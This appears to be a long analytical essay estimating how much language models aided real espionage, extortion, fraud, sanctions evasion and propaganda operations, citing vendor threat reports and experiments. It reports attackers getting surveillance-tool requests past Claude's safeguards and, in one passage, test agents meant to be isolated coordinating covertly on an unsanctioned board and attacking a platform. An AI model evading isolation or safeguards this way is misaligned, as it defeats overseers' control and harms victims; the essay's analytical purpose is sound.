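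Beaumont's complaint is mostly about whether the report helps defenders. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised a problem that matters more for measuring uplift. She said outsiders still did not know "which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which ones standard tools could have handled. She also wanted to know how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Klein's figure of ten people does not settle these questions because it has no breakdown by task.

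Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have used a private one. She suggested the group may have wanted Anthropic to notice. If she is right, the campaign was partly a demonstration, and its methods may not be typical of espionage.

The claim that Claude kept records is better supported than the claim about autonomy, because Anthropic could directly observe Claude writing the files. How useful the files were to the operators afterwards is harder to establish, since much of their use would have happened away from Anthropic's platform.

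### Campaign memory and shared instructions

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes similar records in a second espionage operation, run by GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included at least two undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and also researched vulnerabilities. It saved target lists, stolen passwords, the state of each intrusion and standing instructions, so that a new session could continue a campaign already under way. A lead agent also divided work among many other agents running in parallel.

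The findings from each round of GTG-10007's reconnaissance went into a project memory and expanded the list of targets for the next round. Some of the group's data collection and research kept running while its members were away. The group extracted student data from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The operators were more directly involved once an intrusion was under way, but the model still did much of the work inside victims' networks, such as listing machines and collecting passwords. Anthropic notes that across its cyber cases, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results.

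The influence operation GTG-84006 mainly stored instructions. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front. The operators used a shared agent platform on which each workspace had long-term memory files containing approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One operator added the movement's founding doctrine for others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing material without a person directing each session, and the same instructions applied in every workspace. A committee still approved content, and reviewers passed corrections up to managers.

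GTG-10007's memory saved the next session from repeating work, and it changed as the group learned more about its targets. GTG-84006's files were meant to keep the writing consistent, so they could stay much the same for weeks. With them, a new contributor could write in the approved style without asking a colleague, which replaced some of the training and supervision an editor would otherwise provide.

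In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test developed a shared record that nobody had planned, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

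### Whether the records made the difference

None of these cases has a comparison group, and some details suggest that keeping records was not enough to succeed. GTG-1002 documented its work in every phase but got into only a handful of about thirty targets, so documentation does not explain why some attacks worked and others failed. GTG-84006 had elaborate memory files, yet Anthropic placed it in the second of six categories for reach and could not confirm how much genuine engagement it attracted. Success may also lead to more records, because an operation that gets further has more to write down.

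Experiments on ordinary tasks can isolate the effect of records. KC and Budathoki (2026) ran the one closest to a handover between attackers, in *Handoff Debt*. They had an agent start fixing a fault in a real software project and interrupted it at set points, such as after its first edit or first test result. A second agent then took over from the same files. In some runs it received nothing else, and in others it also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings.

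The researchers created 181 handovers from 75 faults and ran each one with every combination of the four kinds of record and three successor models, for 2,172 runs in all. Each cell below gives the share of faults fixed, then the median number of recorded events (the agent's actions and the results its tools returned).

| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
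| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Files and full log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Files and summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Records reduced the median number of events by 20 to 59% and the amount of text the second agent processed by 42 to 63%. They had a smaller effect on success. The full log helped all three models, but the two kinds of notes led to a statistically significant improvement only for Devstral, which had done worst without them. The log's disadvantage is its size, which made the median opening prompt about nine times as long as with either kind of notes.

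The records helped most when the first agent had failed a test and begun to respond. At that point the best record raised Devstral's success rate by 19.4 percentage points, probably because the files showed what had changed but not what the first agent had tried and ruled out. However, even the agents that received only files inherited a partly finished repair, which is a kind of record. Someone who took over from an intruder and inherited nothing would be worse off than any agent in this experiment. Repeating the reconnaissance could also alert the victim, a risk that doesn't exist when fixing software.

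Wu and colleagues tested note-keeping within a single long task. They added a second agent that watched the first one work, kept notes, and decided when to remind it of something. With this help, the weaker of two Claude models completed 45.9% of 85 tasks in a computer terminal, up from 37.6%, or seven more tasks. The stronger model went from 43.5% to 45.9%, or two more tasks. On 278 simulated customer-service conversations, the weaker model gained 6.8 percentage points and the stronger model gained 2.5.

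Stored notes may not account for most of the weaker model's gain. In a further comparison on the customer-service tasks, the weaker model solved 55.0% alone and 61.2% with the full system. It solved 60.8% when the researchers removed the notes and let the second agent comment only on recent steps. The second agent was the stronger of the two Claude models, so much of the improvement could have come from its advice. The notes look more useful if airline, retail and telecom tasks count equally, because the full system then scores 64.3% and the version without notes scores 61.0%.

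Some tasks depend much more on records. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested an agent on 36 searches in which it had to keep going until it found a required number of items. The agent succeeded 44.4% of the time with a record of the pages it had already searched, and 72.2% of the time when the record also held documents it had seen but not yet submitted. The task resembles working through a long list of targets, where losing count wastes effort. But the system with the fuller record also helped turn those documents into submissions, so part of the gain came from software doing some of the agent's work.

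He et al. compared ways of storing information, not memory against no memory. On web searches with very long histories, a small GPT-5 model solved 6% of tasks when it received the whole history. Eight of nine memory systems did better, and the best reached 28%. On shopping tasks with shorter histories, the same model solved 1% with the whole history and none with any of the nine systems. When a task required exact details, looking up the original text also worked better than using condensed notes. Intruders need exact details too, since a password with one wrong character doesn't work.

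General background helps less than an account of the current job. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested the files that many programmers write to introduce a software project to a coding agent. Model-written files slightly lowered success rates and developer-written files raised them by 2.4 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant. Model-written files also raised costs by at least 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no improvement in three Python projects either, but it was too small to rule out gains of less than about 10 to 15 points.

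GTG-84006's memory files may still have been useful. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally followed the instructions in the files, even though this did not help them solve more problems. Following instructions is much of what a propaganda operation needs when it wants hundreds of posts to use the same sources and avoid the same words. GTG-10007's saved campaign state is closer to the handover notes in the coding experiment, which suggests that it greatly reduced repeated work and increased successful intrusions by a smaller amount.

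That saving may matter more to some attackers than others. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the stronger model gained less, so better models may benefit less from records, unless attackers use those models for longer operations. The experiments measured how well records helped agents continue the work, whereas GTG-1002 relied on people to approve each stage. If those people were the bottleneck, the most valuable record was probably the report that let them judge several hours of work in a few minutes. None of the experiments measured how much time such a report saves people, or how many false entries they would catch while reading it.

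## Sorting stolen data and choosing targets

A thief with a complete list of a million stolen files still has to decide which to open. A fraudster with a million email addresses has to decide whom to pursue, because following up takes time and most people will never pay. How much a language model helps with these choices depends largely on how bad a wrong choice is for the attacker.

### When sorting pays

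Many scam emails claim to come from Nigeria, although most people recognise the story and delete it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the story's absurdity helps the scammer. Sending emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with people who reply takes time. An outlandish story puts off people who would reply but later back out, which leaves the scammer more time for the most gullible.

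The argument rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a share d of people would pay if approached. Each of them brings a profit of G, and each approach to anyone else wastes C. Approaching everyone earns, on average per person,

dG − (1 − d)C

Approaching people is profitable on average only if dG is greater than (1 − d)C, where d is the share of people who would pay, G is the gain from each person who pays, and C is the cost of a wasted approach. If one person in a thousand would pay (d = 0.001) and G is $1,000, dG is $1. The attacker then loses about $9 per approach when C is $10, and earns about $0.90 per approach when C is $0.10. The break-even value of C is almost exactly $1.

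A language model can lower C by handling the correspondence. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted this in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, soon after chatbots became popular. They argued that the labour of persuading people limits scams more than the number of replies does, and that one scammer with a chatbot could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. The scammer could then use a subtler story that fools more people, which would also raise d. The article offered no data on real scams.

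A model can also improve the sorting. Herley assumes that the attacker gives each person a score, and in his main examples the scores of payers and non-payers form two overlapping bell curves. Sorting accuracy is the chance that a random payer scores higher than a random non-payer. The table applies this setup to a million people, 1,000 of whom would pay, and assumes the attacker contacts the number of people that yields the most profit.

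| Cost of a wasted approach | No sorting, everyone approached | 90% accurate sorting | 99% accurate sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Loss of $8,990,000 | Profit of $210,000 | Profit of $733,000 |
| $0.10 | Profit of $900,000 | Profit of $921,000 | Profit of $973,000 |

When each approach costs $10, sorting turns a heavy loss into a profit. An attacker whose sorting is 90% accurate approaches about 15,100 people and finds 358 of the 1,000 who would pay. When each approach costs 10 cents, the same sorting adds only about 2% to the profit.

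These figures assume the sorting itself costs nothing. If each approach costs $10, an attacker could spend up to 21 cents per person on 90% accurate sorting before losing money. The same sorting is worth only about 2 cents per person if each approach costs 10 cents. A model that makes persuasion cheap therefore makes sorting less valuable. Sorting remains valuable where the next step still takes a skilled person's time, as it often does in extortion and espionage.

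Herley's calculation rests on the assumptions that the risk of arrest is negligible and that the attacker has no competitors. But contacting a million people is far more likely to attract the attention of banks, email providers and police than contacting 15,100, so careful sorting has a benefit that the table omits. Herley also treats d and G as fixed, although people who have received ten similar messages become harder to fool, and those who do respond may bargain.

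Attackers also do not know these numbers in advance. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the density of payers by a factor of ten and the ratio of gain to cost by a factor of five, and believes the sorting is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate. The attacker then earns about 1/6,900 of what they expected. Improving the sorting usually requires examples of people who paid, which are hardest to find when payers are rare. A language model may ease this problem because it can judge a person's messages without training on past victims, but the attacker would still have to approach people to find out whether its judgements were accurate.

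Defenders can exploit this weakness by adding decoys, plausible targets that yield nothing. With Herley's 90% accurate sorting and a gain per victim 20 times the cost of an attack, cutting the share of targets who pay from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of victims by a factor of 45. Cutting it from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces them by a factor of about 3,500. False passwords in a company's files could have a similar effect on a thief if trying each one takes time or money.

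### What models found in old emails

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) applied similar economics to stolen data in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They argue that attackers have had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on everyone. Ransomware takes the second approach, because nearly everyone wants their files back and it is impractical to search a million computers for something more valuable. A model that reads each victim's files could let attackers tailor attacks to a large number of victims.

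The researchers tested this on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords, comparing language models with the pattern-matching software companies use to stop leaks of sensitive data. The software found slightly more than 300 passwords with a precision just below 70%, so nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600 with a precision above 95%.

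The software cost $1.50 to run on the whole archive, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, which is still only about a fiftieth of a cent per email. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is the better choice if each password is worth more than $0.40, assuming a person could remove the false results for free. They warn that people emailed passwords more often in Enron's day, so the comparison between the two methods is more useful than the totals.

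The model's advantage over the software was larger in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into these languages, the software found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The model's results varied by about 6% between languages. The model's advantage matters for espionage and for criminals who steal from companies abroad, since their best alternative may be hiring a translator.

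The second test required judgement. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all the emails to and from each employee and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague, without any hint to look for affairs. The evidence was spread over many messages, none of which contained a phrase that a search program could have matched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that did this reliably, and running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars. The emails had been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

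Two other tests show how strongly results depend on the material. In 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, a model flagged 767 possible social security numbers, of which 708 (92.3%) were real. The older software found only 142, partly because it often misread poor scans. In a random sample of one million images from the web, a different model flagged 210 as containing sensitive financial information, but only 12 did.

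In the image test, the model wrongly flagged only about 0.02% of the harmless images, but real financial documents were so rare that this still produced 198 false alarms, more than 16 for every real document it found. At about a cent per image, the search cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each real document. Some of the Kennedy pages, by contrast, each held hundreds of social security numbers.

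Carlini and colleagues argue that such errors matter less to attackers than to legitimate businesses, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This is right when a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but in Herley's calculation each failure costs C, and a high enough C eliminates the profit. The same stolen archive can lead to both kinds of failure. Trying a wrong password takes a second, but threatening to expose an affair that never happened can waste days and alert the victim.

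The paper also includes a test of finding software flaws, which allows a rough comparison. For $270, a model examined 200 little-used browser extensions and reported 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including three serious flaws, at $90 per serious flaw. They concluded that all the attacks they demonstrated, whether finding flaws or mining data, were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but that falling prices would soon change this. Models have since become cheaper and much better at finding flaws, so the 2025 prices do not show which use now helps attackers more.

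### What went in and what came out

Three months later, a real case resembled the tailored extortion the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations including healthcare providers, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files.

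Claude helped the attacker turn stolen financial records, medical records and personal details into extortion demands. It analysed each victim's finances to suggest an amount, and the attacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, in notes that cited the victim's own figures. Claude also wrote what the attacker called "profit plans", which compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it. Anthropic's simulated example of a plan has sections on the victim's cash holdings, salaries and donors.

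This work raises G in the formula, because a demand based on a victim's actual cash can be higher than a standard price and still be possible to pay. However, one person could read 17 sets of accounts in a few days, so the model probably saved more labour by finding and organising the relevant records than by choosing how much to demand. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid, so it is unclear whether the tailored demands earned more than standard ones would have.

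The same report describes a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum who used Claude to sort data that malware had collected from victims' computers. Claude turned a record of the websites each victim visited into a profile that grouped the sites into categories and ranked them by how often the victim used them. These profiles could help a criminal choose whom to attack next and how.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes four more cases in which AI turned large amounts of data into something much more usable. GTG-50014 refers to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it.

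| Group | What went in | What came out | A likely result of bad sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | An organised collection | Analysts never see an important document |
| GTG-50014, data thieves | Passwords and access keys from many sources, including 1.8 million Android apps | Working credentials, graded for resale | A login fails |
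| GTG-50029, a lone political hacker | Leaked and stolen databases with tens of millions of rows | A website for looking up political opponents by name | The site exposes the wrong person |
| GTG-34007, Iranian security units | 155,216 posts on Twitter | A list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts | Officials watch the wrong person |

GTG-20006 most closely matches the intelligence service with more stolen material than it can read. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports that link the actor to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign. The actor took mail from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and registry data on over half a million companies. It also combined guest records from hotel systems with data from the guests' own devices to choose further targets,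 many of them connected with Ukraine. Sorting stolen data therefore helped the actor choose whom to target next, so it is not useful only in the last phase of an attack.

Organising this material could mean anything from putting files into folders to judging which ones a drone analyst should read first. The difference affects how much AI helps an attacker, because ordinary software can sort files by date, sender or type, but recognising an important file that lacks the expected keywords requires understanding its contents.

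GTG-50014's work is easier to assess. One affiliate downloaded the 1.8 million apps and ran an existing scanning program over them to find access keys that developers had left in the code. The system passed verified keys to a chat group organised by source, with more than 100 types. The language model's judgement mattered less here than in the Enron affair, because the scanning program did much of the searching and a login attempt can show whether a key works. The model may have contributed more by building and connecting the system's parts. In a separate theft, affiliates used AI agents for nearly all of the work and copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

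GTG-50029 also used AI mainly to build a tool, in this case a searchable database of stolen records. The French-speaking hacker targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 tracked organisations, partly through a previously undocumented software flaw. One person built the whole database, which combined records from these thefts with older leaks, including health identifiers and data from justice systems. It converted phone numbers and identity numbers into standard formats so that records from different sources could be matched, and ranked the results of each search. Its purpose was triage, although much of the work was programming. Anyone could search the finished database without a language model, so banning the hacker's account would not have disabled it.

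In the Iranian case, GTG-34007, there were about 4,000 posts for each account on the list. This ratio doesn't show how selective the list was, because the report does not give the number of accounts that wrote those posts. The analysis also mapped relationships between accounts, which researchers did with ordinary software long before language models. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but many requests to build surveillance tools got past its safeguards.

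In another case from the September 2026 report, a model chose whom to approach. GTG-14010, which Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator was looking for people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur military units for money. Claude turned the conversations into profiles that noted money troubles, separated families and lost political faith. It also scored candidates by how approachable they seemed. Each approach took days and could expose the operation, so C was high and good sorting was valuable. Claude also helped write messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies, which made each approach easier for an operator who did not speak the language.

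### False matches and missed documents

Several of these operations depend on deciding that two records belong to the same person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) measured how well language models can do this. The models extracted clues from what people wrote online, searched a large set of candidates and judged whether two accounts had the same owner. With the system set so that 99% of its claimed matches were correct, it correctly linked 45.1% of accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their owners' LinkedIn profiles. The comparison method linked 0.1%.

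On a harder task, linking Reddit users across different film forums, only 2.8% of the correct matches could be found at the same precision, up from none. A surveillance agency could find more by accepting less certain matches, but more of them would be wrong. A fraudster who picks the wrong person loses time, whereas an agency that puts the wrong person on a watchlist may lose almost nothing, even if that person is questioned or arrested. Agencies therefore have less reason to be careful, and under Herley's formula, which counts only the attacker's costs, a long list would be the best choice.

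A model can also make unimportant material look important, as Claude did with public information in the GTG-1002 campaign. The risk is probably greater when an operator asks for leverage over a particular person, because the request implies that there is something to find. In data extortion, victims provide a partial check because they know what is in their own files and can challenge a false claim, but an official who receives a list of suspected dissidents has no such check.

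Human review catches some of these errors, and sorting leaves few enough files for a person to check. If a model flagged 1% of the million stolen files, a person could review those in 28 hours, compared with sixteen months for all of them. The reviewer would notice files flagged by mistake but would never see valuable ones the model had missed among the other 990,000. An operation could estimate these losses by reading a random sample of the rejected files, but if only a few dozen of those were valuable, even a sample of several thousand would probably contain none.

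### The missing comparison

None of the published cases includes an estimate of how long the same sorting would have taken without a language model. Anthropic says that several groups processed stolen data "at volumes no individual human operator could manage manually". That is surely true, but a keyword search could also handle those volumes. The best alternative to a model varies by task, but it is usually a combination of ordinary software and low-paid readers.

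The Enron tests allow a rough estimate of how much the model helps an attacker. A simple program found half as many passwords as the model for a small fraction of the price. No program could have found the affair, so without the model a person would have had to read the emails. Reading half a million emails at ten seconds each would take about eight months of full-time work and cost $8,000 to $16,000 at Conti's wages for repetitive tasks. The model would have cost several thousand dollars in early 2025, so it was probably cheaper than a badly paid reader, though not by a huge factor. The reader would also have needed good English and the ability to remember who had written to whom months earlier.

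## Procurement, staffing and report writing

Ordinary offices pay people to buy supplies, manage staff and write reports, so we can usually name the job a model took over. Companies that sell the models often name it when they describe operations they have shut down, but they rarely say how many people did the work before or whether the operation would have hired anyone. Those details would show whether the model saved a group the wages of clerks it already employed or let a lone operator who could never have afforded a clerk do something new.

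### Buying and bidding

GTG-27006, a Russian buyer in Anthropic's September 2026 report, claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The buyer wanted goods with both civilian and military uses, including German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar-cell wafers made for space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude helped write briefings in which the buyer acknowledged to their director that European trade controls ruled out direct supply, and proposed bringing goods in through a third country.

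Claude also looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and wrote specifications for Russian government tenders. Together with software that operates a web browser, it collected prices and links for roughly 40 items per tender, merged the buyer's spreadsheets and copied the results into project-management tools. According to Anthropic, this completely automated what would otherwise have been a lot of manual work for a procurement clerk.

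If a clerk needed fifteen minutes to price an item, each tender would take ten hours. Saving that time is useful, but clerks are cheap, and companies were using software to collect prices long before language models. Using Claude for the letters may have saved more, because the bureau would otherwise have needed someone who could write business correspondence in three languages and keep to a cover story. The letters presented the buyer as part of an unnamed research organisation and hid who would use the goods. A hired translator would have learned what the bureau was buying and might have told others. Claude also worked out how an unofficial import chain into Russia operated and what each stage cost, which is closer to a trade consultant's job than a clerk's.

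The buyer still chose what to order, and suppliers still had to agree to sell. Anthropic mentions that the buyer won one contract, to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit, and described one order as already shipped. Anthropic does not say whether the magnetometers or the wafers arrived. If few suppliers would deal with a Russian customer, getting one to agree was the main obstacle, and Claude helped mainly by letting one person write to more suppliers.

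Anthropic says procurement of this kind is particularly hard to catch because a request for a quote, a tender document or a supplier search looks mundane on its own. The briefings to the director, however, openly described the purchases as a way around European controls. Like the terrorist groups' ledgers, a report to a superior can incriminate whoever wrote it, and if a model helps to write it, the model's provider may be able to read it.

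GTG-17001, which Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer, used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo weapon, apparently for the Chinese navy. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer and used the criticisms to revise the next version. At five pages a day, one person would need eight weeks to write 200 pages, so Claude may have saved proposal writers, and the colleagues who would normally read their drafts, months of work.

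Much of a weapons project cannot start until somebody approves the proposal, so finishing the document sooner could bring the whole project forward. That depends on how the customer makes decisions. If a navy considers new weapons once a year, finishing a proposal two months before the review does not start the project any sooner. Anthropic does not report whether anyone approved this proposal. Claude also did engineering work. It helped specify the logic that aims the weapon and times its response, and it wrote parts of the software. Anthropic says Claude sped up both the compliance paperwork and the engineering, but does not say how much time it saved on each.

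Other users wrote proposals for surveillance systems. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help propose a system that would compare transport bookings with police records. The system would warn the authorities when people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build it, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used such a system. GTG-14010, the operation that sought informants in Syria, also used Claude to draft bids and brochures for surveillance platforms. A persuasive bid may matter more to a contractor than good software until the client signs.

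### Hiring, paying and supervising people

Some frauds consist largely of personnel work. In schemes that investigators attribute to North Korea, people use false identities to get remote IT jobs at foreign companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes accounts whose activity resembled these schemes, although OpenAI could not establish the users' locations or nationalities. Core operators generated résumés tailored to particular job advertisements, looked into tools for tracking applications, and wrote advertisements to recruit contractors. The contractors seem to have used ChatGPT to complete applications and to ask the core operators about payments and which identities to use.

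The model replaced people who would have written résumés, and probably some who would have coached applicants, since it also answered interview questions as they came up. In earlier campaigns the operators had prompted it by hand for each false identity, but now they were starting to automate this. They still needed people in the United States to receive the laptops that employers send new staff, so that somebody elsewhere could use them. A script can produce hundreds of résumés in a day, but each job requires a host for the laptop and a worker who can do enough of the work to keep the job, so more applications don't help once hosts or workers run short.

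OpenAI could not assess whether the schemes succeeded. It said AI had probably made the operators more efficient but had also exposed them, because OpenAI's investigators could see every stage of the process.

The division of labour between models and people is easier to see in the case of GTG-15001, a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting after using up their quota. There were about three AI profiles for every human one. The human profiles belonged to gig workers, who made live video calls and followed customers on social media to convince them that the app was genuine.

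Claude's personas sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person who wrote one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so matching Claude would have taken about 350 people working every day. That figure exaggerates the saving, because the studio's gig workers already had a faster method. A small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. If a worker could do this every ten seconds, about 60 people could have sent as many messages as Claude did.

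Most of this labour was chatting with customers, which was the fraud itself rather than clerical work. The clerical part was paying gig workers for each message and call, and tracking which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio's own software did the tracking, though Claude may have helped to write it.

Romance scams run from Southeast Asia can be organised much like sales departments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Date Bait, an operation very likely based in Cambodia that targeted Indonesian men. Online advertisements led them to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT and some automation played receptionists and later "mentors" who pressed for increasingly large payments. The operation tracked performance across departments called Lead Generation,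 Reception Team and Supervisor Team.

ChatGPT also produced daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to them and a "kill" value, which was the amount the scammers hoped to extract at the end. The scammers calculated these values themselves, so ChatGPT was only writing up their triage. It also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, which would otherwise have required an interpreter.

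The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. Victims passed from one worker to another and somebody had to keep track of who was handling whom, so the daily report was probably useful. But a shared spreadsheet could have done much the same job. The translation would have been harder to replace, because the supervisors could not have managed the workers without it.

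Scam centres also house their workers, which creates more administration. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around Poipet, Cambodia, whose users kept records of workers' debts, fines, salary deductions and loan repayments. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but the records fit public reports of criminal groups that lure workers with job offers and trap them through debt.

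In such a compound, the ledger contributes directly to the harm because the debts help keep people there. The model's contribution could still be small, since a gang can track debts in a notebook.

Administration was also a minority use. Only some of the Poipet users did it, and OpenAI says that most scammers' requests in 2025 were for fairly simple tasks such as translation. OpenAI does not say how many of the translated messages were to victims, as part of the fraud, and how many were to colleagues, as administration. It says that scammers mostly added AI to their existing methods to work faster and on a larger scale.

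### Managing propaganda

A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to manage staff and produce content for a local radio station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Anthropic labels the case GTG-04001 and links the operator to an influence organisation that began as part of the Wagner mercenary group. Claude drafted job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles against criteria that Claude had helped write, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral name.

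Claude did the work of a personnel manager and part of an editor's. The scoring may have mattered more than the contracts, because it let one coordinator quickly check whether a newsroom was following the Russian line. The operator still set that line and supplied the topics and talking points. The reused templates suggest that most of the planning was done before anyone used Claude.

The three accounts in GTG-34001 were linked to Iranian state propaganda institutions and used Claude mostly for planning. Claude produced operating manuals, sets of false personas, target databases and documents for a ministry, including a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence work and a plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic says this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office.

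That comparison assumes that the institutions needed all these documents, but large bureaucracies produce many plans that nobody carries out. At least one of the institutions had people to carry them out. A command room in Mashhad ran a content operation in which dozens of activists repackaged public reports from Iran's security services so that they appeared to come from elsewhere. Paid campaigns then spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Claude may have replaced planners and translators, but the operation still depended on the activists and on paid promotion.

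Several other propaganda operations used ChatGPT to report on their own work. OpenAI named one of them Sneer Review, a network probably based in China that posted comments on TikTok and X. Its operators had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. The review covered timelines, platforms and routine tasks such as checking that each account still worked, and OpenAI found that the network's behaviour closely matched this description. The operators also asked for an essay on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law.

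In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and matching memes online, but its most-viewed YouTube video had only four views in late November.

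That sequence is an unusually direct test of uplift. The operation planned without the model's help, and it would presumably have produced a status report anyway, because its organisation required regular ones. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. ChatGPT saved an official some editing time, which is a small gain for an effort of that size.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They used ChatGPT to write and edit work reports, extract usernames, remove links and format data for worksheets. A spreadsheet formula or a short script could have done most of the formatting, so the benefit of using ChatGPT for it was that the operators didn't need to know how to write one.

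### Whether the paperwork brought an audience

Anthropic and OpenAI rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The operations below all used a model for office work.

| Operation | Office work the model did | How the content reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, Russian | Reports to a superior | A false research centre with local staff | Five |
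| GTG-04001, Russian | Contracts and staff scoring | A radio station founded in 2017 | Four |
| GTG-34001, Iranian | Manuals, plans and target databases | Paid promotion and sympathetic channels | Three |
| Sneer Review, probably Chinese | A performance review | TikTok and X accounts | Low Three at most |
| High Five, a Philippine marketing firm | Client pitches and statistics | Five TikTok channels and Facebook comments | Two |
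| Probably Chinese accounts, June 2026 | Work reports and worksheets | Fake X accounts | One |

Every operation used a model for office work, but their ratings vary widely and seem to depend much more on distribution than on that work. Anthropic reported that most of the influence content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media outlets. OpenAI noticed that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. It concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them was probably a main cause of the difference.

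In the slowest-stage model, most of these groups were limited by the lack of an audience, which neither better administration nor more writing would provide. GTG-54002, a commercial operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, yet reached only Category Two. Established outlets can provide an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that placed long articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American news outlets.

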